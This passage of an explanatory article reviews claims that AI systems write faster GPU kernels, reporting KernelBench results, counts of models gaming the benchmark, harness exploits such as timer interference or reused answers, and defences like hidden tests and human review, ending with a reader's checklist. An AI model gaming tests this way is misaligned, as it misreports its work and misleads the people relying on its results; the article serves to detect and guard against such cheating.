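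Telling the model not to cheat did not reliably help. The researchers repeated the GPT-5-mini experiments with explicit instructions against gaming:

| Agent | Gaming cases, original prompt | Gaming cases, with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 9 | 1 |
| With μCUTLASS | 50 | 95 |
| With guidance based on the hardware limit | 3 | 11 |
| With both | 35 | 19 |

Gaming fell in two versions and rose in the other two. Each version was run only once, so some of this could be chance. Instructions to write real kernels worked better. With μCUTLASS, the number of attempts that only called PyTorch fell from 345 to 51.

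### Verified speedups in 2026

The results that survive these checks are much smaller than Sakana's launch claim, but several are well above 1x:

| Test | Speedup after checks | Baseline | Cheating found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, all KernelBench levels | 0.88x | PyTorch eager with TF32 | 0.9% of the fast kernels from all models that had passed the tests |
| GPT-5-mini, 59 KernelBench tasks | 1.56x | PyTorch | Up to 35 gaming cases in this version of the agent |
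| GPT-5.2, 59 KernelBench tasks | 2.85x | PyTorch | At least 13% of attempts excluded |

The rates in the last column measure different things. The 0.9% is what remained after other tests had removed most of the bad kernels, while the 13% is what the filters caught.

The speedups aren't a ranking of the models either, because GPT-5.5 wrote five independent answers per task without feedback, while the Nvidia agents had 40 attempts and could learn from each one. The Nvidia agents could also use 16-bit arithmetic on 32-bit tasks, which may account for part of their gain. The fastest accepted kernels for each task across all the Nvidia runs have a geometric mean speedup of 3.91x.

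Lin and colleagues' agents also made real progress. Their median score against the PyTorch reference was 0.732, which means a typical result closed about 63% of the gap between the reference and the hardware limit.

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) report in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* that kernel-writing agents can also beat torch.compile. They trained GPT-5 to write kernels, using code analysis and a language-model judge to detect reward hacking. With one attempt per task, the model's geometric mean speedup was 0.81x. As part of an agent that could test and revise its code, it reached 2.12x and beat torch.compile on 72.9% of tasks. The agent is a product of their company, Makora, so an outside test would make the result more convincing.

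One of GPT-5.5's best individual results was a GELU kernel that ran 8.5 times as fast as PyTorch eager and passed every hidden test. It was faster because it did everything in one pass, while PyTorch ran seven separate kernels, each reading from and writing to main memory. The speedup is real, but torch.compile is also designed to fuse operations this way, so some of the gain may be available without a new kernel.

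### Costs and false alarms

Testing a kernel on extra inputs adds little time. Lange and colleagues say that compiling a kernel takes at least a minute, while most KernelBench v0.1 tasks take PyTorch no more than 15 ms to run. On those tasks, a hundred more runs of a kernel that matches PyTorch's speed would add at most 1.5 seconds. Review by language models takes more resources, and human review takes the most, so it makes sense to save human time for the fastest results. Lin and colleagues require human review before any kernel becomes a new baseline.

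A stricter correctness test can reject kernels whose errors are harmless and raise the average speedup of those that remain. When Zhang and colleagues tightened their tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's success rate on Level 1 fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speedup rose from 0.90x to 1.25x. The stricter test rejected many kernels that sum long lists of numbers, because adding in a different order produces harmless rounding differences. Those kernels tended to be slow, so removing them raised the average. Anyone who reports an average speedup for only the kernels that passed should also report how many failed.

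Defences can also block legitimate code. Lin and colleagues' ban on extra GPU streams rules out some valid optimisations, but they accept this because large language-model kernels usually gain little from them. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) used language models to find and repair weaknesses in KernelBench's harness. The repairs cut the success rate of known exploits from 62% to 0%, but one also blocked a standard way to compile CUDA code.

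The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab warns that new exploits appear after each fix to the harness and are often harder to detect. It recommends inspecting high-scoring kernels carefully even when they pass every automatic check.

### A checklist for published speedups

A reader can ask these questions about any claim that an AI system has written faster GPU code:

1. Is the headline number typical, or is it the best result? Look for a median or geometric mean over all tasks, including failures.
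2. What is the baseline? It should be the fastest option a user could easily turn on, at the same numerical precision.
3. Does the task require real work? A wasteful reference program or a constant answer can produce a huge speedup.
4. Is the time physically possible? Compare it with the hardware limit for the least work that gives the right answer.
5. Did the kernel pass on inputs that the model and the search had never seen, including negative, large and very small numbers?
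6. Could the kernel interfere with the timer or reuse an earlier answer?
7. Did a person read the fastest kernels before publication?
8. How many results did the authors reject, and why?
9. Can outsiders download the code, and has anyone reproduced the top results with their own timer?
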